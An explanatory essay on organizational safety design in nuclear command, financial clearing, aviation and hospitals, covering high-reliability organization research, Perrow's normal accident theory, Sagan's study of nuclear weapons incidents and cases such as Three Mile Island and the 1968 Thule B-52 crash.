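# High-reliability organizations and safety by structure in nuclear command, financial clearing and aviation

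## Single points of failure and irreversible actions

Some organizations control actions that nobody can take back, such as firing a nuclear missile, releasing a very large payment or committing a loaded airliner to takeoff. Over several decades, the people who run nuclear forces, financial clearing and civil aviation have built rules and equipment to keep any one person, part or company from causing a disaster, whether by doing the wrong thing or by breaking down. These safeguards are often elaborate, and they guard against different dangers.

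Two officers must turn their keys at the same moment to launch American land-based missiles, so neither can fire alone. But the president alone can give the launch order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president doesn't need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that the missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the crews receive an order. After launch, nobody can disarm them or call them back.

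### The basic terms

A single point of failure is one part, person or firm whose failure alone brings down the whole system. If a household has only one front-door key, for example, nobody can get in when it goes missing. Single-point authority is an arrangement in which one person's decision is enough to set off an action, such as emptying a bank account that requires only one signature. Unlike a spare key, a spare signatory with the same powers would not help, because either signatory could still empty the account alone while following every procedure.

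An action is irreversible if people cannot undo its effects, or can do so only with great difficulty or expense. Shredding the only copy of a will is strictly irreversible. Money sent to a stranger's account may come back after a year in court, but anyone designing a safeguard can treat that transfer as irreversible too.

Redundancy means having more than one part or person able to do or check the same job, such as a spare tire or a spouse who reads through the tax return before it is mailed. It helps only to the extent that the parts are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not cause the failure of another. Without independence, a single cause can defeat several supposedly separate safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, a power cut will silence two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket. The US Federal Aviation Administration listed redundancy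 and independence as separate design principles in guidance it issued in 1988, and added that one principle alone is seldom adequate.

American air traffic control suffered a failure of this kind on November 13, 2026. A technician from L3Harris, the company that maintains the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a routine change from copper wire to fiber. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* summarizes the preliminary account that the FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress. In that account, a fault on the primary fiber line interfered with the router's configuration, the technician went ahead anyway, and the resulting traffic on a backup line overwhelmed parts of the network. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centers for high-altitude traffic then reported intermittent radar and communications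 on both their primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). The centers had redundancy, but both sets of lines were exposed to the same flood of messages.

L3Harris and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, still dispute who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Duffy blames the way L3Harris configured a sound device. On either account, work at one remote site was enough to disrupt most of the country. Technicians had installed the same devices on the network at least 68 times before without trouble, so earlier installations had not revealed the weakness. A firm can also be a single point of failure. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* draws attention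 to the FAA's reliance on one contractor for an essential service.

### Authority and ability

*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the launch arrangements of the nine nuclear-armed states and distinguishes the legal or political authority to decide on a launch from the physical ability to carry it out. In most of these states, and perhaps all of them, authority sits much higher up than ability. A president, for example, has no missile keys and must rely on a launch crew that has no right to decide on war.

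The usual safeguard at the lower levels is the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to act together. They may have to make two movements simultaneously, or each may hold part of a code. Lewis and Tertrais point out that dividing the ability to act in this way makes it more likely that weapons will fire only when the proper authority orders it.

The two-key rule stops one officer from starting a war alone, because the other can refuse to turn the second key, but it does not stop a reckless order that the president gives through the proper channel. In that case, both officers compare the codes, find that they match, and turn their keys. The second officer is there to help establish that the order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise, so adding a third or fourth officer with the same instructions would not change the outcome. If anything, the better this division of the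 ability to launch works, the more completely the decision belongs to the one person who holds the authority.

An organization can also divide the authority to act without dividing the ability. If a charity's rules require the trustees to vote on any large payment, but only the treasurer knows the banking password, the treasurer can still empty the account in an afternoon without a vote.

The people in the chain of command can refuse a launch order, which places some informal check on the president. Nobody knows how strong this check is, and it is probably weakest when time is shortest. At least one American submarine captain has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification before obeying a launch order in peacetime. But Lewis and Tertrais expect that military discipline would lead to obedience in the vast majority of cases, and that even an irrational order might go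 through in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service likewise thinks that doubts about an order's legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal.

Single-point authority can itself be a safeguard, which makes the problem harder. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, recalls that President Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself to limit what his generals could do. This meant that far fewer people could misuse the bomb, but the president still could.

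### The always/never dilemma

Anyone who guards a dangerous action has to worry about two errors, wrongful action (taking it when they shouldn't) and failure to act (not taking it when they should). For example, a fire exit must keep burglars out but let people escape a fire, and a second bolt that slows burglars also slows the people inside.

Nuclear weapons pose what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma: they must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver's 2017 testimony to a Senate committee, explains the reasons for both requirements. Deterrence depends on an adversary's belief that the United States could strike back even after a devastating attack. If a clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable, an adversary would have a strong reason to strike first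 and early in any crisis. The United States therefore spends large sums on robust communications and constant training. But even one detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilization. American warheads therefore carry sensors that block detonation unless they detect the physical conditions of a real delivery, such as the expected spin and change in altitude, so that a dropped bomb does not explode. Some weapons also had permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent arming until someone enters the right code.

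In nuclear command, measures that prevent harm when something breaks can make it harder to carry out a lawful order, and vice versa. A force that "fails safe" does no harm, but it may also "fail impotent", meaning that it cannot carry out the order. An adversary who suspects this may be tempted to attack.

The clearest historical case is pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as when an attack has cut off Washington. President Eisenhower gave such an authorization in 1957. Between his administration and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held this authority, according to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. For this to work, a commander who has lost all contact with the president must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order. That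 commander can therefore also issue an unauthorized order that looks valid to everyone further down. Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation strengthens "always" but weakens both "never" and civilian control, which they treat as a third requirement.

The balance designers choose on paper may differ from the one they get in practice. In his testimony, Feaver described a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions from senior levels give subordinates more reason to find workarounds to do their jobs, and their superiors may not know about them.

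Safeguards in nuclear command, finance and aviation shift the balance between the risk of wrongful action and the risk of failure to act. Requiring a second approval makes wrongful action less likely and failure to act more likely, since either approver may be asleep, unreachable or mistaken. Giving a second person the power to act alone has the opposite effect, because the job gets done if one of them is missing, but either can do it wrongly. Both arrangements count as redundancy, and it is easy to install one while hoping for the benefits of the other. A few improvements at least partly avoid this tradeoff. Feaver, for example, favored spending on whatever gives a president and advisers more time to think, provided that the weapons stay usable.

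The right balance also depends on the consequences of each error. When the FAA lost confidence in its network in November 2026, it halted departures across the country for about four hours. By that evening airlines had canceled some 5,000 flights and delayed more than 10,000, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). This failure to act was expensive, but the planes already in the air landed safely. Aviation officials can usually accept this kind of error. Nuclear planners believe they cannot, because in their field either acting wrongly or failing to act could end in a nuclear war.

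### Three fields and their irreversible steps

Nuclear command is the set of people, procedures and equipment through which a president learns of an attack, chooses a response and sends an order to the forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the United States relies on around 250 separate systems, by some estimates, on the ground, in the air and in space, and they must keep working during and after an attack. A launch cannot be reversed. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Warning the president and transmitting the order would take up part of that time, and analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A president who wanted to strike first, with no attack under way, would not face this deadline, and Knight-Boyle notes that officers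 could use the extra time to ask questions and bring in advisers.

In financial trading, a clearing house that acts as a central counterparty (CCP) becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If a bank agrees to sell bonds and collapses before delivering them, the clearing house must find the bonds elsewhere and cover any loss from money it has collected for the purpose. Traders therefore depend on the clearing house's survival instead of one another's, which makes it a possible single point of failure. The irreversible step is settlement finality, the legal point after which nobody can revoke a payment or transfer. Trades in American shares normally settle one business day after the deal, which leaves a night to catch a mistake, but systems that settle large payments one by one as they arrive leave no such gap. When a member defaults, the clearing house typically has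 a few days to sell or transfer what that member held, and prices may move against the clearing house during that time.

Two pilots fly an airliner, while controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart. The most abrupt irreversible step in a flight comes during takeoff. Beforehand, the crew calculates a decision speed, called V1, up to which the aircraft can still brake to a stop on the remaining runway. Above V1 they are committed to flying, even if an engine has just failed, and if a fault appears right before V1, they have about a second to choose. At cruising altitude, the crew usually has minutes or more to correct a mistake. But they cannot stop in midair to think or wait for a repair, so the aircraft needs systems that keep working after something has broken.

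The three fields differ greatly in how often their safeguards face a real test. Airlines test theirs every day, on tens of thousands of flights in the United States alone, so a weak procedure has many chances to cause a minor incident before it causes a crash. Clearing houses face a serious test only when a large member defaults, as Lehman Brothers did in 2008, and years may pass between such defaults.

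No president has ever sent a real launch order through the present nuclear system. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, before that system existed. Knight-Boyle shows that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the written directive, and that the president's exclusive authority first became formal policy in 1948. Since then, rehearsals, missile tests and false alarms have exercised parts of the system. Eight decades without a known unauthorized detonation are some evidence that the safeguards against unauthorized use work, though Feaver told the Senate that there had been far too many close calls. There is almost no evidence of how a president and the crews would behave with ten minutes to decide and real missiles on the way. The best-known research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technologies for long periods with far fewer serious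 accidents than expected, began with operations more like airlines than nuclear command, where people do the dangerous work every day and can learn from it.

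## How high-reliability organizations work

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying high-reliability organizations. They wanted to observe organizations that could easily have had a disaster and hadn't, whereas people who study accidents usually begin with a disaster and work backward. They chose the FAA's air traffic control system, the power operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered US Navy aircraft carriers, the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant among the original sites, while Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, says the group added it later.

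These organizations did not fit what most theorists believed at the time. Many assumed that organizations learn by trial and error, but nobody can learn to keep airliners apart that way, because the first error may be a fatal collision. Others, most notably the sociologist Charles Perrow, argued that accidents were to be expected in systems this complicated and fast-moving.

The reliability of aircraft carriers was the hardest to explain. Air traffic controllers and utility staff had long training, careful selection and stable teams. But *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes carriers with young and largely inexperienced crews. Half the officers left every year, and the ships' working routines had to be rebuilt about every 18 months.

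The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations found they faced similar problems. The researchers then followed the two carriers, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. They mostly watched and talked to people. Roberts explains that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because both assume the researcher already knows the basics. According to Bourrier, the group did not intend to give recommendations. La Porte thought an academic's job was to understand these systems, not to design them.

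### Training and checking on the flight deck

An aircraft carrier launches and lands planes on a short, moving runway crowded with fuel, weapons and running engines. According to Rochlin and colleagues, probably no one in the Navy knows every task this takes. The manuals mostly record past errors and forbid people to repeat them, with little about how to fit the tasks together. The crew has to learn that at sea, and almost the entire crew turns over about every 40 months.

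Chief petty officers, senior enlisted specialists who moved between similar ships, kept some of the knowledge aboard and taught the officers nominally above them. Many officers had also served on other carriers. Because people came and went continually, even during a deployment, newcomers could learn from those already doing the work.

Nearly everyone was therefore teaching and learning at once. A typical lieutenant commander was trying to master his present job, train his juniors and learn about his next post. Rochlin and colleagues came to believe that the turnover helped, because it kept people from the complacency of a stable workplace and set young officers with new ideas against old chiefs who defended proven methods, so that people constantly questioned even standard procedures. This is an interpretation, since they had no low-turnover carrier for comparison.

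The Navy once shortened a ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish its training during a difficult exercise. The crew succeeded, with some allowance from the referees, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

The crew checked one another's work during landings. An arriving aircraft catches a cable stretched across the deck, and machines below deck, called arresting-gear engines, brake it. The crew must set each of the four engines for the weight of the incoming aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can pull out the aircraft's tailhook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck.

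Separate teams set the four engines by hand in different compartments, so a slip by one team did not affect the others. Only a mistake in the control tower could make all four wrong at once, and the tower had its own cross-checks. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be monitoring the communications channel while two stations repeated the settings. Experienced listeners paid little attention to most of the chatter but reacted almost instantly to anything out of the routine.

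By the time the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, its crew had made about a million individual settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced deck officers and chiefs estimated that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the whole fleet in 20 years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million. At that rate, an average ship would have a better than one-in-three chance of getting through a million settings without a serious error, so the Enterprise's record is not conclusive evidence of unusual reliability. The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how many errors the listeners caught.

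The listeners guarded against wrongful action. The Navy also needed people who could take over a job if someone failed to act, but a ship has little room for spare departments. Most officers and many senior enlisted men therefore knew several jobs besides their own. Some units also normally worked below capacity so they could take on another unit's tasks if it failed.

### Authority that moves

A carrier's formal military hierarchy is steep, and the researchers often saw the constant orders and salutes they had expected, but not during flight operations. Officers from different units planned the next day's flying by arguing, in person and by phone. Each pressed for what his unit needed and resisted demands that would compromise its safety. They took a dispute to a superior only when they reached an impasse, which was rare.

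Events on the flight deck could happen too quickly for a sailor to ask anyone before acting, so even the lowest-ranking sailor had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately if circumstances called for it. Superiors might criticize the decision afterward, but they did not penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

This is a form of single-point authority that covers only stopping, so a junior sailor could halt the flying but could not order a launch. Giving so many people this power makes sense when a mistaken halt delays flying by a few minutes and a mistaken landing may destroy an aircraft and kill its crew. It is riskier when stopping is dangerous, for example because the aircraft overhead are running out of fuel.

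Rank still mattered, and Rochlin and colleagues thought it made the informal cooperation possible, because officers had a settled place in the hierarchy and each stood to gain if the unit did well. The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague.

La Porte and Paula Consolini described how authority shifts in a 1991 article, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. They distinguished three modes of operation within the same organization:

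- In routine mode, people follow standard procedures and superiors make the decisions.
- In high-tempo mode, such as when many aircraft arrive close together, rank matters less and people follow whoever has the relevant skill and the latest information. Colleagues may gather around an overloaded air traffic controller, for example, to help look for conflicts.
- In an emergency, such as a fire on deck, people take up roles that they have rehearsed in advance, because they have no time to work out who should do what.

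Moving authority in this way is risky because some people may switch to the high-tempo pattern while others are still waiting for orders. Two people may then act on the same problem, or no one may act on it. Constant practice together presumably reduces this risk, which is another reason the lost weeks of training mattered.

### Shared attention and the five principles

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, worked with Roberts on the related question of how a crew can act sensibly when none of its members sees the whole operation. In *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993), they argued that it can do so when each person pictures how their part of the work fits with everyone else's and adjusts it accordingly. They called this "heedful interrelating". Suppose a sailor sets an arresting-gear engine correctly for the aircraft he was told to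 expect, but misses the news that a different one is landing first. He has done his own task well and still endangered the landing. On this view, a crew of 20-year-olds who work heedfully together can be more careful than a group of highly skilled people who don't.

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research into five principles. Each corresponds to something an observer could look for on an aircraft carrier or in a hospital.

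| Principle | What it asks of people | An observable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a near miss as a warning, even though no harm resulted | Hospital staff report near misses, and managers circulate the lessons |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust the first easy explanation | Investigators look for several causes of a medication error instead of stopping at the nurse who made it |
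| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of what is happening right now | A dozen sailors monitor the settings for a landing |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain the errors that get through | Officers learn other jobs so that they can take over in an emergency |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | A junior sailor halts flight operations |

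In the 1999 paper, the fifth principle was "underspecification of structures", meaning that the organization does not fix in advance who will handle each problem. Weick and Sutcliffe later replaced it with "deference to expertise", which is easier to explain but does not require that authority shift to different people as problems change. A rule that the senior surgeon decides every surgical question might count as deference to expertise, even though it fixes in advance who decides.

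These principles are mostly about how people pay attention. An older list of findings from the three organizations, reported by Roberts, also included backup systems, continuous training and many communication channels. Nuclear-powered carriers, for example, used 20 different communication devices. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on Weick and Sutcliffe's work, points out that the pair do not highlight some factors that other researchers considered very important. A manager who teaches the five principles but provides no spare staff or training time has copied only part of what the Berkeley group saw.

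### Whether the practices explain the safety record

Roberts acknowledges that most of this research "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers begin by picking organizations they already think are, or should be, highly reliable. Studying only these organizations doesn't show that the practices they share make them reliable. A carrier with a poor safety record might also have had frequent radio chatter and outspoken junior sailors. Bourrier says that the Berkeley group chose its cases deliberately and decided in advance that they were high-reliability organizations. It never intended to test a large sample.

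Watching a successful organization also does not reveal which of its habits matter. Roberts tells an apocryphal story about an officer who saw a member of a US Army gun crew standing to one side with his arm out and his fist clenched each time the gun fired. Nobody could say why, until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man was holding the horses. The Berkeley researchers knew little about the history of the organizations they studied, and Roberts thinks they probably missed some practices that no longer served a purpose.

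Perrow accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied, which might have affected their judgment. The researchers depended on the Navy for access, and they called it their "gracious host" in the 1987 article, which appeared in a Navy journal. But they also reported the rushed training and warned that the Navy was reluctant to admit when it was not ready.

Rochlin and colleagues suggested one rough comparison, with the Soviet Navy, which was fitting out a large nuclear carrier in 1987. They predicted that it would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and would probably lose lives in the process, citing its more rigid structure and weaker on-the-job training. But the Soviet Navy also had no experience with large carriers, so even a string of accidents would not have shown whether structure, training or inexperience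 was to blame.

Researchers also have no agreed definition of high reliability. In 1993 Rochlin proposed six criteria, which mostly concern the demands on an organization. For example, it must stay safe to be allowed to continue, it must also perform well, and it cannot easily trade one for the other. None of the criteria sets a maximum accident rate, so an organization could meet them all and still have more accidents than a similar one. The common description "fewer accidents than expected" does not solve this, because it depends on how many accidents someone expected. Rochlin regretted the label "high reliability" because he thought it implied a fixed standard of performance, and he suggested "reliability-seeking" instead.

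Whether an organization looks reliable also depends on which parts of it researchers study. The Berkeley group studied flight operations, which are only one part of a carrier's work. In a note to the 1987 article, Rochlin and colleagues mention that the Enterprise, one of the two ships they followed, had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. They thought a difficult exercise, combining parts of what were usually two, might have been partly responsible. The accident was serious, though it did not happen on the flight deck. The navigation bridge worked under more formal and traditional rules, and Roberts thought something like the deck's rule on stopping would help there too. The grounding fits the theory, but a single accident is very weak evidence for it.

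These organizations also had resources that others may lack. A carrier has thousands of people aboard and spends weeks practicing before it deploys, and no competitor can undercut the Navy by skipping the practice. A regulated utility can often recover approved safety costs from its customers. Rochlin and colleagues told the Navy that its level of safety required a minimum budget, particularly for experienced chiefs and time at sea. The carriers did face financial pressure, as the shortened training period shows, but what happened when training was shortened suggests that their safety depended partly on money.

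### What happened when hospitals adopted the principles

Hospitals are a better test because many have deliberately introduced the principles, and they already count injuries to patients. American hospitals became interested after the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* drew attention to deaths from medical errors. Their programs typically include training in error prevention, short daily safety meetings, closer investigation of errors, and coaching by colleagues.

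The most impressive results come from a 2019 review by the VA Evidence Synthesis Program, which assesses research for US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. The reviewers found four comprehensive programs that tracked serious safety events, in which a departure from good practice seriously harms a patient. These events fell by 55% in a group of Ohio children's hospitals and by 83% at Nationwide Children's Hospital after two years, by 67% at Cincinnati Children's after four, and by 100% at Genesis Health System after nine.

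None of the four studies compared the hospitals with others over the same period. The reviewers note that other changes, such as the introduction of electronic medical records, may have helped, and they rated the strength of the evidence as low. All four programs also used the same consulting firm, and they could be expensive. Between 2007 and 2012, Nationwide increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 and the budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. The 25 extra staff might well have reduced harm even if they had followed other principles.

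The staff surveys at Cincinnati also fit the theory poorly. Staff reported better organizational learning and feedback about errors, but they saw no change in whether colleagues responded punitively to errors, and they said communication had become less open. If the program reduced harm mainly by getting people to speak up, both openness and colleagues' responses to errors should have improved.

More recent reviewers have found only slightly more evidence. Fricke, Galligan and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes*, could include only two studies. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched for studies published from 2016 to 2025 and included 11. They concluded that the principles are associated with better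 patient safety, but they did not assess the quality of the studies, many of which compared staff or hospitals at a single point in time. One study, by Vogus and Iacobucci, surveyed 1,685 nurses and found that medication errors and falls were less common where "reliability-enhancing" work practices were more common, but this may only be because well-run wards tend to have both more of these practices and fewer errors and falls.

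Another study in the review, by Lyren and colleagues, followed 32 children's hospitals from 2012 to 2015. Serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days. Rates of eight of nine common hospital-acquired conditions, such as infections and pressure ulcers, also fell, by 9% to 71%. A fall across so many hospitals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group, so the fall could reflect a general improvement in children's hospitals.

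Such a change is much harder to measure in a single hospital. At those rates, a 300-bed hospital that is always full would have about eight serious events a year before the program and six afterward, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Sculli and colleagues had this problem in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), their study of a three-year program at the Truman VA Medical Center in Missouri. Reports of less serious events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, and potentially serious events, which staff had caught before they caused severe harm, fell from 104 to 42. The number of events that actually caused serious harm did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues report this result in their review, but they contradict it in their discussion by counting the study among those that found a reduction in serious events.

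*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) tested whether hospitals that apply high-reliability principles more fully have less harm. It compared 25 children's hospitals' scores on a high-reliability questionnaire with an index of serious harm. The overall score had no significant association with harm (odds ratio 0.91, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05). Higher scores on the safety culture part of the questionnaire were associated with less harm (odds ratio 0.63; 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95), but this may be due to chance because the researchers tested several scores on a small sample. Only 25 of the 95 hospitals invited were included in the analysis, and they may not be typical.

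The most informative study so far, by Sawyer and colleagues, is the only one in the 2026 review with a comparison group. It compared the first 18 VA facilities to adopt the principles with 121 others. The 18 improved more on several measures of safety culture. Their scores for openness about errors, for example, rose by 4.95 points, against 3.25 at the others. Their staff also reported more safety events. But adverse events, which harmed patients without killing or permanently injuring them, increased slightly at the 18 facilities while they decreased at the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events.

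Morales and colleagues think that the increase in adverse events probably reflects better reporting. That is plausible, and it is a problem for the whole literature, because a program that encourages people to report errors will make a hospital look more dangerous even if it is becoming safer. Deaths and permanent injuries are harder to overlook, but they are so rare that even a study of 139 facilities may miss a modest improvement.

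The comparison was also not random, because the VA had picked the 18 facilities for their already better safety performance, more committed leaders and more engaged staff. This could explain some of their larger gains in safety culture, and it makes the lack of a clear advantage on serious events more disappointing. The programs do seem to get staff to report more, but there is not yet good evidence that the five principles themselves reduce serious harm, rather than the extra staff, the consultants or other improvements hospitals were making at the same time.

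## Why added safeguards can cause accidents

The hospital programs assume that an organization can become safer by working at it. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who criticized the Berkeley researchers, thought that for some technologies this would never be enough. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He didn't think the company had tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he came to believe that a serious one would eventually have happened even if it had tried hard.

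### Complexity and coupling

Any part of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators, so designers add backups, buffers and alarms. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way nobody anticipated and defeat these safeguards. How vulnerable a system is to this depends on how its parts interact and how tightly they are coupled.

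On an assembly line, interactions are linear. A breakdown in the middle holds up the later steps, but it will not combine unexpectedly with a breakdown at the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can also disrupt the earlier one. Operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. Perrow calls such interactions complex.

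In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly follows another, leaving little room to intervene. Operators cannot delay a step, change the order or substitute something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can teach an absent professor's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision the next term.

Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two dimensions:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
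|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, failures interact before anyone understands them and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow called the result a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he meant that it follows from the way the system is built, not that it is frequent. Most accidents, even in these industries, are ordinary, preventable component failures.

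Combining tight coupling with complexity also creates a problem of authority. Tight coupling requires central control, because the response must be fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity requires local control, because only operators close to a small, odd failure are likely to understand it. Perrow thought one organization would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to have both. He found that risky systems usually leaned toward central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer. The aircraft carriers seemed to manage both by shifting authority as the pace of operations changed, but they could also delay or divert aircraft, so they may not have faced the hardest form of the problem.

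Perrow's remedy was for society to abandon some of the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, cut others back sharply, and redesign the rest to be simpler and looser, even if that made them less efficient.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators used this water to carry heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started automatically, but workers had left valves closed after maintenance, so the water could not get through. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

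The plant had recently installed an indicator light for this valve. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, not its position. When the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

By now, emergency pumps were forcing water into the reactor. The operators' instruments showed a high water level because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing the water up. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency flow when the reactor needed it. More than two hours after the accident began, someone arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve, and the crew closed another valve behind it. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core might have melted without the newcomer, which could have released a large amount of radiation.

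Perrow counts four failures: the stopped pumps, the blocked backup, the stuck valve and the misleading light. The first three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four by itself. Investigators blamed the operators for reducing the flow, but the designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could produce such readings.

Perrow complains that investigators who find two conditions at an accident site rarely look for plants that had both conditions and no accident. His own argument has the same weakness because it relies on accidents, and the Berkeley group has the reverse problem because it studied only successes. Three Mile Island shows that small failures can combine in this way, but not how often they do.

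The light was a safeguard that misled people, but the other three failures did not depend on it. The 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan is a simpler case. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a piece of zirconium that the builders had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

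### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of the American nuclear forces. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had strict discipline, ample money and an apparently excellent safety record.

He first drew up rival predictions, which Borrie reproduces in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute. If the high-reliability researchers were right, leaders would put safety first, duplication would make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, and the organization would learn from its mistakes. If Perrow was right, safety would compete with other goals, duplication would make the system harder to understand and encourage people to take risks, and fear of blame would distort the reports people could learn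 from.

Sagan found several near-accidents that outsiders had not known about, and judged that the records fit Perrow's predictions better. *Limits of safety* (1995), his short statement of the findings, gives three reasons why nuclear weapons safety is limited. Extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads failures quickly between systems, and members of the organization have their own interests, which hinder learning.

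A communications failure on November 24, 1961 shows how redundant links can share a hidden cause of failure. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, lost every link to the air defense headquarters and thus to the missile-warning radars. Because the links were supposed to take independent routes, the only possible explanations seemed to be an enemy attack or an incredible coincidence. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. All the routes actually passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

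The record on learning from accidents was mixed. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), three of the four safety devices on one bomb failed, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion. The Air Force still kept flying armed bombers around the clock for another seven years. According to Borrie, the Air Force also resisted new safety devices for its warheads in the 1970s because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

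### The bomber over Thule

One of these armed bombers was itself a safeguard. From 1961, a B-52 regularly circled above Thule Air Base in northwestern Greenland, where a large radar watched for Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the bomber's crew could see whether an attack had destroyed the base or a cable had merely failed. This worked during the November 1961 blackout, when headquarters reached a B-52 near Thule by radio and learned that nobody had attacked.

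On January 21, 1968, the crew on this mission were cold, so one of the pilots drew extra hot air from the engines into the cabin. He had stowed foam cushions over a heating vent before takeoff. The heater malfunctioned, the cabin became uncomfortably hot, and the cushions caught fire. Captain John Haug declared an emergency about 90 miles south of the base. Within five minutes the crew had emptied their fire extinguishers and lost electrical power, and thick smoke kept the pilots from reading their instruments.

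The crew stayed aboard until they saw the base's lights directly beneath them, then bailed out. Six men survived. The co-pilot, who had given up his ejection seat to rest, died trying to leave through a hatch. The empty bomber flew on, turned around and hit the sea ice seven miles west of the base. Military.com's *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland...* (2026) reports that the conventional explosives in all four hydrogen bombs went off, but safety mechanisms prevented a nuclear explosion.

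The blasts scattered plutonium over the ice. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) describes a round-the-clock operation to scrape up the contaminated residue in the Arctic winter, followed by an underwater search for a missing weapon component. The searchers never found the component, which a Danish study later concluded was part of one bomb's second stage.

Sagan asked what would have happened if the bomber, which was there to help people tell an accident from an attack, had hit the radar. Headquarters would have lost the radar and the bomber at the same moment, so the accident could have looked like a surprise attack on Thule. The only other source of information would have been an unreliable undersea cable. If one of the bombs had also exploded, the false evidence of an attack would have been even stronger.

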